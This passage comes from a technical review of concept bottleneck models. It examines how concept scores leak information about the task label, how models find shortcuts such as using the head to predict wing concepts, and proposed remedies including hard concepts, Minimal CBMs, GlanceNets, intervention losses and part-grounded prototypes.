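The receptive field had the largest effect. Limiting each feature to a 33-pixel patch lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%, and smaller patches lowered it to 32% and 16%. Concept accuracy fell too, because a small patch can't show a whole shape or pattern.

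That second drop must explain some of the fall from 72% to 43%, because class-level concepts identify the species, and predicting more of them wrongly leaves less information about the species, whatever evidence the model uses. The experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of improper evidence.

The result is clearer for joint training, where the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The task loss made the scores more useful for identifying species but less accurate for the named concepts, even though each feature still came from a small patch.

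Sharing features added no species information here and lowered both accuracies. The cosine scores probably caused the drop. A single vector can't point towards several different concept vectors at once, so it can't fully match both the colour and the pattern of the same wing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about sharing in ordinary CBMs, which don't have this restriction.

Saralajew and colleagues call the 33-pixel BagNet with separate features, cosine scores and concept-only training the fully constrained configuration. They note that its 43% accuracy is close to the 37.5% achievable from the true annotations. But the model was trained on class-level labels, whereas the 37.5% is based on instance-level annotations. When the model is trained on instance-level labels, its scores support only 25% accuracy, so on this comparison they contain less information about the species than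 the annotations do.

### The head as a stand-in

In the constrained model, one can trace each concept score to the patch that produced it without an attribution map. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the centre of this patch lay within about 34 pixels, in a 224-pixel-wide image, of the relevant body part. They included only cases where the part was visible, the worker was fairly certain of the concept, and the model correctly predicted that the concept was present.

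| Body region | Close to the part, class-level labels | Close to the part, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a randomly placed patch would land that close to the right part about 7% of the time. With class-level labels, the model's patches for tails and legs did so less often.

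The patches for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly on the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive, so with class-level labels a patch of head can predict every concept of the species. Restricting the receptive field doesn't prevent this. Brendel and Bethge had seen something similar in their networks, which often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

Instance-level labels weakened the shortcut because some photographs of a species now had a concept that others lacked, and the model could not predict this difference from the head alone. The improvement was limited in a stricter test, where the researchers compared pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow throat. The patch for a concept was closer to its own part than to the other one in 57% of cases with instance-level labels and 52% with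 class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

### Blurring the evidence

A CEM has no comparable patches to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues used a test that works for any model. They blurred the body part a concept describes, measured how far the concept's score fell, and compared this with the effect of blurring an unrelated part or a random area. Both models were trained on class-level labels. The last two rows follow from the differences they report.

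| Blurred area | Fall in score, constrained model (scale −1 to 1) | Fall in score, CEM (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Blurring the relevant part hardly changed the CEM's scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This fits the probe results, since the label predictor can respond to changes in the vectors that don't appear in the scores. A user who looked only at the scores would not learn why the prediction changed.

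A small fall in a concept's probability can correspond to a larger change in its logit. If the logit falls from 6 to 3.5, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.971. Blurring an unrelated part had nearly the same effect as blurring the relevant one, which is stronger evidence than the small fall in probability. This matches what Raman and colleagues found for the CEM when they covered bird parts with black patches.

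The constrained model responded much more, but often to the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered the score by 0.755 for concepts that describe the head, but blurring the relevant part lowered it by only 0.135 for all other concepts.

### How far the results reach

Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the 37.5% reference depends on annotations by one worker per photograph, that all the results come from a single dataset, and that they did not test interventions. They tested only whether the scores depend on the evidence a person would check before intervening.

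The ablation also leaves out some models. It has no jointly trained ResNet-50, so it can't show whether joint training adds as much species information when the network already sees the whole bird. Every model in it uses cosine scores, so it doesn't test the effect of vector length.

The backbones differ in more than patch size. A 3×3 convolution has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels and a 1×1 convolution has one, so replacing 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones to shrink the patch also removes trainable weights. The networks in *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of tiny objects in large images, have 2.5 times as many filters to compensate. BagNets also shrink the image less as it passes through the layers. Saralajew and colleagues therefore present the ablation as evidence of where species information enters and don't claim to measure each cause exactly.

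Raman and colleagues found that depth matters more than the receptive field, but they measured how far a concept score can move when someone deliberately alters pixels outside the concept's region. Saralajew and colleagues, who emphasize the receptive field, measured how well the scores reveal the species in ordinary photographs, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

These quantities don't always change together. On Raman and colleagues' scenes with two shapes, deeper networks were far more vulnerable to altered pixels, but their Oracle Impurity Score, a measure of leakage between concepts, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth. A small receptive field also doesn't guarantee resistance to altered pixels. The template takes the highest score from anywhere in the image, so painting a patch of black wing into the sky could raise the score for "black wing" even in a BagNet.

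The experiments also varied different factors. Raman and colleagues changed the depth while holding the receptive field constant, so the receptive field could still affect how easily altered pixels mislead a network. Saralajew and colleagues changed the receptive field by swapping ResNet-50 for BagNets, which have the same basic arrangement of layers, so depth could still affect how informative the bird scores are.

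## Limiting what concept scores can carry

Joint training made the bird concept scores more informative about the species even when each feature came from a small patch. The simplest remedy is to train the concept predictor without the task loss, as both independent and sequential training do. In sequential training, the label predictor still learns from predicted scores, so it can use any pattern in their exact values. Independent training avoids this by training the label predictor only on true concept values, so it cannot learn what the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 might indicate about the label.

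Such patterns arise easily. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) drew points in a plane from four clusters. They gave each cluster a concept value and a label so that knowing the concept did not help predict the label. Their concept predictor separated "present" from "absent" and turned each point's position relative to the boundary into a probability. Because the clusters lay at different distances from the boundary, a classifier given only these probabilities predicted the label with 86% accuracy.

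Independent training leaves this information in the scores but stops the label predictor from learning to use it. This lowers accuracy. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments on the bird photographs, an independently trained soft model identified 72.8% of species, compared with 82.7% for the best joint model. The loss is larger when concepts are missing. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of species.

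### Hard scores and honest uncertainty

Thresholding removes the distances altogether. On Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 50%, which is chance. It also removes the concept predictor's uncertainty, which can help predict the label. In another of their datasets, the points with one of the two labels lie where "present" and "absent" overlap, so an uncertain concept is a strong clue to the label. A model using thresholded concepts reached only 52% accuracy on that dataset.

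Lockhart and colleagues recover the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. They keep it on at prediction time, run the network many times, threshold each run's outputs and average the resulting zeros and ones. This raised accuracy to 95% on the overlapping data and left it at 50% on the four clusters. When they averaged the unthresholded probabilities instead, the leakage returned and accuracy on the four clusters rose to 84%.

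The 95% fits poorly with the usual definition of leakage. The true concept hardly helps to predict the label in that dataset, so nearly all of the gain comes from information beyond the concept. A measure such as concept-task leakage would count the gain as leakage, but Lockhart and colleagues treat it as legitimate. Hard scores can also leak information through their mistakes, and Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage through binary concepts as weaker but not absent.

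### The autoregressive hard model

Havasi and colleagues train the label predictor on true binary vectors and average its predictions over the vectors that the concept predictor considers possible:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c).$$

In practice, they draw 200 concept vectors at random. The exact probabilities still affect the predicted label, but only as weights on complete concept vectors, so the label predictor can't learn to read extra information from them.

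To capture how concepts occur together, their autoregressive version predicts each concept from the image and the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

A correction must then also affect concepts that come earlier in the order. Suppose the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.5, and gives "black crown" 0.9 if the wing is black and 0.1 if it is not. A user confirms that the crown is black. The method samples the wing color as before, so half the draws have a black wing, and weights each draw by the probability of a black crown given that wing color. The black-winged draws get a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.1, so the probability of a black wing rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

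Havasi and colleagues tested the models on the birds and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a patient's early warning score (0 to 15) from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They counted the concepts as correct only if all of them were right.

| Model | All hospital concepts right | Warning score right | All bird concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
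| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicts the label as accurately as the joint models, without their leakage. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concept values, the hard models improved, but the sequential and joint soft models got worse and still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected.

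Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage can't fully explain it on the bird photographs. The independent soft model and the plain hard model fit their concept predictors to the same labels, without any task loss, yet the soft model gets all the concepts right in 48% of photographs and the hard model in 68%. The soft models trained for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150, which may explain the gap. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy is equal.

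The autoregressive model's two bird results, 81.4% and 81.7%, are also suspiciously close. With class-level labels, each species has one fixed combination of concepts. A predictor that receives its own earlier predictions can use them to identify the species and predict the remaining concepts, so its prediction of "black crown" may depend more on its predictions about the wing and beak than on the crown itself.

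Training on the birds went from 150 passes of 51 seconds each to 200 passes of 83 seconds each, which raised the total time from about two hours to more than four and a half.

### The cost when concepts are missing

A hard model cannot use information that its concepts lack, and the PartImageNet results of Alshami and colleagues show how much this can limit accuracy. The true concept values support only about 12% task accuracy there. Hard models reached 9% to 10% and soft models 71% to 75%, so around 60 points of the soft models' accuracy must come from something in the scores other than the concept values.

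All six models predicted 98% or 99% of the concepts correctly. Comparing their lists of predicted concepts would show almost no difference between a model that gets the final prediction right a tenth of the time and one that gets it right three quarters of the time.

A large set of concepts can still be incomplete. Pascal-Part has about four times as many concepts as classes, yet hard models reached only 52% to 70%, compared with 80% to 83% for soft models. Part of this gap may arise because hard models are difficult to optimise, as Alshami and colleagues also report, and the hard models' results vary widely.

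To get around the problem, Havasi and colleagues add unnamed binary concepts, which the network learns from the task loss alone. They used 100 for the bird data. This side channel closed the gap to the joint soft model when they trained with only some of the named concepts. A small extra network can estimate the unnamed concepts from the named ones, so a user can switch the side channel off and get a prediction that depends only on named concepts. Corrections still worked with the side channel on, though less well on the bird data when the named concepts covered just one or two groups of attributes.

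### GlanceNets

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) treats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the concepts were "four" and "five", and the leakage appeared on images of all the other digits. A GlanceNet is designed to detect that such images differ from its training data.

In Marconato and colleagues' model, an encoder turns an image into named concepts and unnamed factors. A decoder reconstructs the image from both, but the label predictor receives only the named concepts. During training, the concept vectors of each class gather around a central point. At prediction time, the model rejects an image if its vector lies too far from every centre or if the reconstruction is too poor. The researchers set the thresholds so that 95% of the training images pass.

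They repeated the digit experiment, training only on fours and fives, and measured leakage as $2\,|\text{accuracy} - 0.5|$, which is 0 at chance. Leakage was about 28% for a CBM, 2% for the GlanceNet, and 30% for the GlanceNet without its rejection step. In a similar test with simple shapes, position determined the label but barely varied in training. Leakage there was 80% for the CBM, 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection, and almost zero for the full GlanceNet.

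Rejection explains nearly all of this. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and gave them random labels. If the other 15% had leaked at the old rate of 30%, overall leakage would have been 4.5%. The scores seem to contain as much extra information as before, but the model makes few predictions from them.

A GlanceNet therefore does little about leakage on familiar images, the kind that occurs on PartImageNet. It also rejects about one in twenty ordinary images. *GlanceNets* reports good agreement between scores and concepts on two artificial datasets with labels for only 1% of the images, but on celebrity photographs agreement improved with more labels. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) lists the need for a moderate number of concept labels as one of the method's main downsides.

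### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training never asks for a bottleneck in the first place. Let $z_j$ be the score for concept $j$ before the sigmoid. The lowest average concept loss that any classifier can achieve from $z_j$ is

$$H(c_j \mid z_j) = H(c_j) - I(z_j; c_j).$$

Reducing the loss therefore means increasing $I(z_j; c_j)$, the information that the score contains about its concept. The expression does not depend on what else the score contains, so if $z_j$ were a vector, it could hold a copy of the whole image without increasing the loss. Even a single number can hold extra information. For a concept that is present, logits of 4, 5 and 6 give losses of 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, so a network can use that range to encode the species with little effect on the loss.

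Their remedy, the Minimal CBM (MCBM), adds a penalty on the excess. The goal is that once we know the concept, the score tells us nothing more about the image, or $I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$. The score depends only on the image, so this quantity equals

$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = \mathbb{E}_{x, c_j}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big( p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, p(z_j \mid c_j) \big) \Big].$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are identical. The distribution $p(z_j \mid c_j)$ describes the scores of all images with the same concept value, and it is hard to calculate. Replacing it with a simpler distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ gives

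$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big( p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, q(z_j \mid c_j) \big) \Big] = I(z_j; x \mid c_j) + \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big( p(z_j \mid c_j) \,\|\, q(z_j \mid c_j) \big) \Big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is an upper limit on the excess information, and lowering it squeezes the excess.

Almudévar and colleagues add random noise with variance 1 to each score, so $p(z_j \mid x)$ is a normal distribution with mean $g_j(x)$. For $q$ they choose a normal distribution with the same variance and a fixed mean $\mu(c_j)$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so the full loss for one image is

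$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big( g_j(x) - \mu(c_j) \big)^2.$$

The new term pulls the score of every image with a bone spur towards 3, whatever the spur's size, and the noise blurs the small differences that remain. If every score misses its target by 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 per concept, which limits the excess information to about 0.007 bits. Over 112 bird concepts, the total is at most 0.8 bits, far below the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

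With the penalty, scores still separate clear images from doubtful ones, because a score of 0 minimises the expected squared distance when an image has an even chance of showing a spur.

A correction is also simpler in this model because it sets the score to 3 or −3, the training targets, instead of a percentile of past scores.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept set. They then measured how much information the scores gave about these properties beyond what the concepts already gave, as a percentage of the original uncertainty. The table compares the plain CBM with the MCBM at its largest $\gamma$.

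| | Robot arm images | Coloured 3D shapes | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out information, plain CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Left-out information, MCBM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Task accuracy, plain CBM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Task accuracy, MCBM | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

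The penalty completely removes information outside the concepts on the two artificial datasets but removes hardly any on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied data. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Task accuracy also fell, which they regard as a sign that the model relies less on information outside the concepts rather than as a defect.

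Their measure can miss the most important leak, though. With the smallest $\gamma$, the MCBM's scores for the coloured shapes revealed only 2.5% about the left-out properties, wall and floor colour. The task was to name the shape, which hard models did with only 30% accuracy from the concepts. The MCBM reached 100%, so its scores must have contained the shape itself.

The MCBM that Alshami and colleagues trained reached 72% task accuracy on PartImageNet, six times what the true concepts support, so the penalty had not stopped extra information from passing through the bottleneck there. Their MCBM also predicted only 72% of the bird concepts correctly, which is worse than always answering "absent" and well below the roughly 96% in Almudévar and colleagues' own tests. Both the accuracy and the amount of extra information that gets through seem to depend heavily on $\gamma$ and the other training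 settings.

### A penalty on all information about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise a different quantity. Writing $h$ for the network's features just before the concept scores, they maximise

$$I(h; \hat{c}) + I(\hat{c}; y) - \beta\, I(x; \hat{c}).$$

The last term penalizes any information about the image in the scores, including information about the concepts, while the middle term rewards information about the label. If the scores contained a hidden code for the bird species, Almudévar and colleagues' penalty would be large. Here, the reward for that code can exceed the penalty, so the method should mainly remove details that are irrelevant to the task.

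The accuracies fit this reading. On the birds, one version of the penalty raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to 72.7%, and of an independent hard model from 64.4% to 68.9%. On aPY, another collection of photographs with labelled attributes, a joint soft model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.0%. The results on AwA2 were mixed. Galliamov and colleagues report both less leakage and better accuracy, and a penalty that reduces overfitting could produce both. But a model with an incomplete concept set should become less accurate when it loses leaked information, so higher accuracy isn't evidence of a tighter bottleneck.

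### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the goal should be to control leakage, not eliminate it. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, so incomplete concept sets are normal. If the image contains information about the task label that the concepts lack, a model has to get it from outside the concepts or do without it and lose accuracy. He considers a large loss of accuracy unacceptable for most uses.

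He calls leakage benign if one can split each concept's representation into a part that an intervention changes, $\bar{c}_i$, and a residual part, $r_i$, that meet two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual parts together to contain what the concepts lack:

$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c).$$

Localisation requires the useful information about concept $i$ to be in the part of the network that the intervention changes. It does not refer to regions of the image.

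To encourage sufficiency, he adds a term to the training objective. It is the task loss after every concept has received its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_Y\big( f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y \big) \Big].$$

The reasoning takes two steps. After a full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts $c$ and the residual $r$, so the lowest loss it can reach is

$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c).$$

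Training cannot change $H(y \mid c)$, so minimising the loss maximises $I(y; r \mid c)$, which is the sufficiency condition. Independent training is the extreme case in which this term outweighs all others. Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows anyway, because it is simpler to read a concept from where corrections put it than to encode it again elsewhere.

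His main experiment uses the 22 bird concepts. A hybrid CBM, with 500 unlabelled neurons beside the 22 concept scores, identified 73.3% of species when trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. The two predicted concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid model also responded well to corrections, whereas large hybrid models trained without the new term barely responded.

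He then compared which concepts had the five largest weights for each species in the label predictor. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared 2.0 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid one should too.

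That conclusion is too generous because five large weights on named concepts do not show how much the other 500 neurons contribute together. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they contribute a lot.

### What the opponents object to

Havasi and colleagues say that a supervisor can never be sure whether a model predicts a concept because the concept is likely to be present or because the score encodes something else. In their example, an animal classifier gives "fur" a slightly higher score than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. To understand why a tiny change in the "fur" score changes the prediction from cat to dog, a user would need to know how that particular concept predictor behaves. Mahinpei and colleagues also call the interpretation of such predictions misleading.

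Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test such claims without a measurable definition of interpretability, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. However, the objection can be made measurable by asking how much of a model's accuracy the displayed concepts account for, as Saralajew and colleagues did with their bypass gap. On PartImageNet, the concepts account for very little of soft models' accuracy. A hard model explains few labels correctly there, but its concepts do account for its predictions.

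The objection to interventions is that correcting a concept score destroys or changes more than the user intended. If the "fur" score also encodes the species, setting it to 1 erases that information. Almudévar and colleagues add that one can't draw causal conclusions about a concept by changing a score that also represents other things.

On safety, Marconato and colleagues warn that CBMs cannot detect when an image lies outside the conditions in which they learned their concepts. Leaked information that helped in training may then mislead the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but regards misleading shortcuts as a general weakness of deep networks.

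Havasi and colleagues' side channel and Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model both put the missing information into unnamed units. The two camps disagree mostly about whether the named scores may carry it as well.

### Corrections in practice

Experiments can most directly settle the part of the dispute about interventions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tests whether benign leakage protects users from harmful corrections. The paper defines a correction as harmful if it raises the average task loss above its level before any correction.

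For example, suppose a model's arthritis score is the sum of 2 points for a bone spur and a contribution from unlabelled neurons. The concept predictor misses small spurs, but the unlabelled neurons have learned to add 2 points only in those cases, so the total is right. When a radiologist corrects the missed spur, the total rises from 2 to 4.

Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. In their construction, the concept prediction is wrong with probability $p$, and the shortfall in sufficiency is the entropy of an event with that probability. For $p = 0.01$ this is only 0.08 bits. The harm is at least $np$, where $n$ can be any positive number because the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, which has no upper limit. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the content of the scores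 can't guarantee useful corrections, since these also depend on the label predictor, and the proof makes this precise.

Verghese and colleagues also point out that $L_{\text{int}}$ only covers the state in which someone has corrected every concept. Real users correct a few. They therefore add a loss for single steps. If $\ell_S$ is the task loss on an image after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is one more concept, then

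$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ \max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S) \big].$$

Each training step samples a few such pairs at random. Training on the term can change the label predictor and the unlabelled neurons but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce the term's value by predicting concepts differently.

They trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

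| | Without either loss | With $L_{\text{int}}$ | With $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Orders with a harmful state on the way | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm on the way (average) | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |

After all 50 corrections, the models without either loss were worse than before by 0.0198 on average, while those with $L_{\text{int}}$ were better by 0.0019. So $L_{\text{int}}$ works as intended once every correction has been made. Before that point, however, nine out of ten correction orders passed through a state that was worse than no correction at all, and the harm in the worst state was almost three times the benefit of the full set of corrections.

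These amounts are probably small compared with the loss of a model that misidentifies 22% of birds, and an order of corrections counts as harmful even if it raises the loss only slightly. The small benefit from 50 corrections is also a concern, since it suggests that the predictions depend little on the named concepts. Some of the corrections may have been wrong, because they relied on concept labels for individual photographs, and those labels are noisy in this dataset.

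The experiment has no leak-free model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the harm leakage causes. Verghese and colleagues note that partial corrections can do harm even with a complete concept set, if they create a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. Harm did increase as the concept set became less complete. In a separate simulation of every order of five corrections, 84% of the orders were harmful when neither loss was used.

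### Corrections on unfamiliar images

A correction should be most valuable when the image is poor, for example when an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that models with a lot of leakage fail in this situation. They added noise to bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. In a plain CBM, each correction sets a score to a fixed value, so once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives the same input for noisy and clean photographs and is equally accurate on both. In a CEM, a correction only selects one of a concept's two vectors, both of which the network computes from the noisy image. Even with every concept corrected, the CEM was significantly less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones.

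Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector $\bar{v}_i$ that is the same for every image and a residual vector $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image. It reduces the residual when the concept prediction is uncertain:

$$v_i(x) = \bar{v}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x),$$

where $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. There is one such vector for "present" and one for "absent". At a probability of 0.95, the model keeps 71% of the residual, and at 0.6 only 3%. They report that corrections help MixCEM on both clean and noisy images, even with incomplete concepts. The safeguard depends on uncertainty rising when images are unfamiliar, as it did with noise. A network that is confidently wrong would keep the misleading residual.

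The evidence on interventions therefore partly supports both sides. Leaky models can respond well to corrections if training prepares them for it, which contradicts the strongest claims against leakage. But that training must cover partial corrections and unfamiliar images separately, and a plain CBM doesn't need the training for unfamiliar images because its corrected scores don't depend on the image.

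### Whether a tighter bottleneck changes the evidence

None of these constraints refers to a region of the image. If head shape always matches wing colour in the same way, a black-wing detector that uses only the head can still give a score of exactly 3 or −3 every time. The Minimal CBM's penalty is then zero, and thresholding changes nothing.

A tighter bottleneck could still help indirectly. If training on the task loss can't make a concept score convey the species, the concept predictor is less likely to learn to use evidence from the whole bird. But training on the concept labels can also teach it to do this if the labels are identical for every bird of a species. On PartImageNet, Alshami and colleagues' hard models placed an average of 14.7% of their positive Grad-CAM attribution on the annotated parts, compared with 14.4% for the soft models.

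## Training concepts on marked image regions

Concept labels record whether a concept is present, but not which part of the image shows it. One remedy is to have people mark the relevant region in some training images, then add a loss that penalises concept scores for depending on other pixels. Another is to build the network so that each score comes from an identifiable part of the image.

### Matching learned prototypes

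Huang and colleagues blame poor grounding on average pooling. An ordinary CBM averages its last feature map over all positions before predicting concepts, which mixes features of the wing with features of the head. Their model instead learns 2,000 prototypes, vectors $p_m$ that each come to represent a small visual pattern. It compares each prototype with the feature vector $z(u,v)$ at every position and keeps the best match:

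$$a_m(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \text{sim}\big(z(u,v),\, p_m\big).$$

A linear layer computes the concept scores from these values. To locate the evidence for "black forehead", one averages the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept.

Three extra losses make these maps more reliable. The first aligns the last feature map with an earlier layer, which is closer to the pixels. The second requires the feature map to flip or rotate when the image does. The third uses a little expert knowledge to group concepts by body part, then pulls the maps within each group together and pushes different groups apart.

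With a ResNet34 backbone, the plain CBM had a trustworthiness score of 21.1, meaning the map's peak was near the correct part about a fifth of the time. Prototypes alone raised the score to 43.2, and all three losses raised it to 70.5. None of the losses uses the positions of the parts. The grouping loss would be just as low if the model used the head for every wing concept and the wing for every head concept, so only the concept labels can link each group to the correct part.

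The advantage did not hold when Yan and colleagues rebuilt the model on CLIP's image encoder. It scored 27.6 on the bird photographs, compared with 56.2 for a sequential CBM. They made the maps with Grad-CAM instead of the prototypes, which may explain part of the difference.

### Location hints from CLIP

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP in place of human marks. A language model proposes concepts such as "black beak", and each concept gets one prototype. The method cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to find the concepts that best match each patch. It then trains the prototypes on an auxiliary classification task in which only the prototypes of those concepts can represent the patch. A further loss makes each concept score depend more on the positions that resemble the concept's prototype.

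On the birds, the area highlighted by Grad-CAM contained the right part 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a label-free CBM. The highlighted area also covered 51% of the box around the part, up from 38%. But intersection over union, which penalizes highlighted pixels outside the box, rose only from 28% to 30%, so much of the gain came from highlighting larger areas. On photographs of cars, intersection over union rose more, from 18% to 30%.

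Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the relevant bird part. Their model kept 79% of its concept score, compared with 87% for the label-free CBM. They acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases. Selvaraj and colleagues found one such bias, that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. Location hints should prevent this kind of error.

How a model uses location information also matters. VLG-CBM uses boxes from an object detector mainly to decide which concepts are present in the training images. In the same comparison, its highlighted areas contained the right bird part only 54% of the time.

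### Prototypes of segmented parts

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, remove the irrelevant pixels before predicting a concept. A segmentation network extracts parts of the image and masks everything outside each part. The model then compares each part $x_i$ with its prototypes and gives prototype $m$ a probability $q_m(x_i)$. Each prototype has its own concept probabilities $\pi_{mj}$, which the part inherits:

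$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x_i) = \sum_m q_m(x_i)\, \pi_{mj}.$$

Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. A user can then review a table showing each prototype as a picture beside its concepts and correct mistakes there. In a test on coloured digits with deliberately wrong training labels, deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their concepts instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

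Colamonaco and colleagues say that masking guarantees that the hidden pixels played no role in the prediction, but the segmentation network sees the whole image, so hidden pixels can still affect the outline of a part. Masking also doesn't control which evidence the model uses within a part. One of their face prototypes combines "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin", so the model could infer "no beard" from the makeup. For the birds, they treated the whole photograph as one part, so the model could use the head to predict a concept about the wing.

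### Assigning each concept to a body part

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns 293 of the 312 bird attributes in advance, each to one of 12 body parts. For each part, the network computes a weighted average of the features of all image patches. The score for "black wing" can use only the wing's average.

This arrangement doesn't ensure that the "wing" average comes from the wing. When trained without marked parts, the model gave the largest weight to a patch on or next to the correct part only 8% of the time. Ramachandram therefore added a loss that pulls the centre of each part's weights towards its marked point, and varied how many training images had marks.

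| Images with marked parts | Largest weight at the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With marks on only 27 images, the model located parts three quarters as accurately as it did with marks on all images. Concept recognition improved much less, with average AUC rising from 0.73 without marks to 0.76 with all of them. For one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model centred its weights on the right parts but still predicted three wrong attributes, each with a probability of at least 0.97.

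Better location did not prevent leakage either. The jointly trained model identified 89.0% of species, compared with 77.1% for a sequentially trained version. Ramachandram attributes the gap to species information in the exact values of the joint model's scores. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts ruined the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's.

### Lesions and anatomical zones

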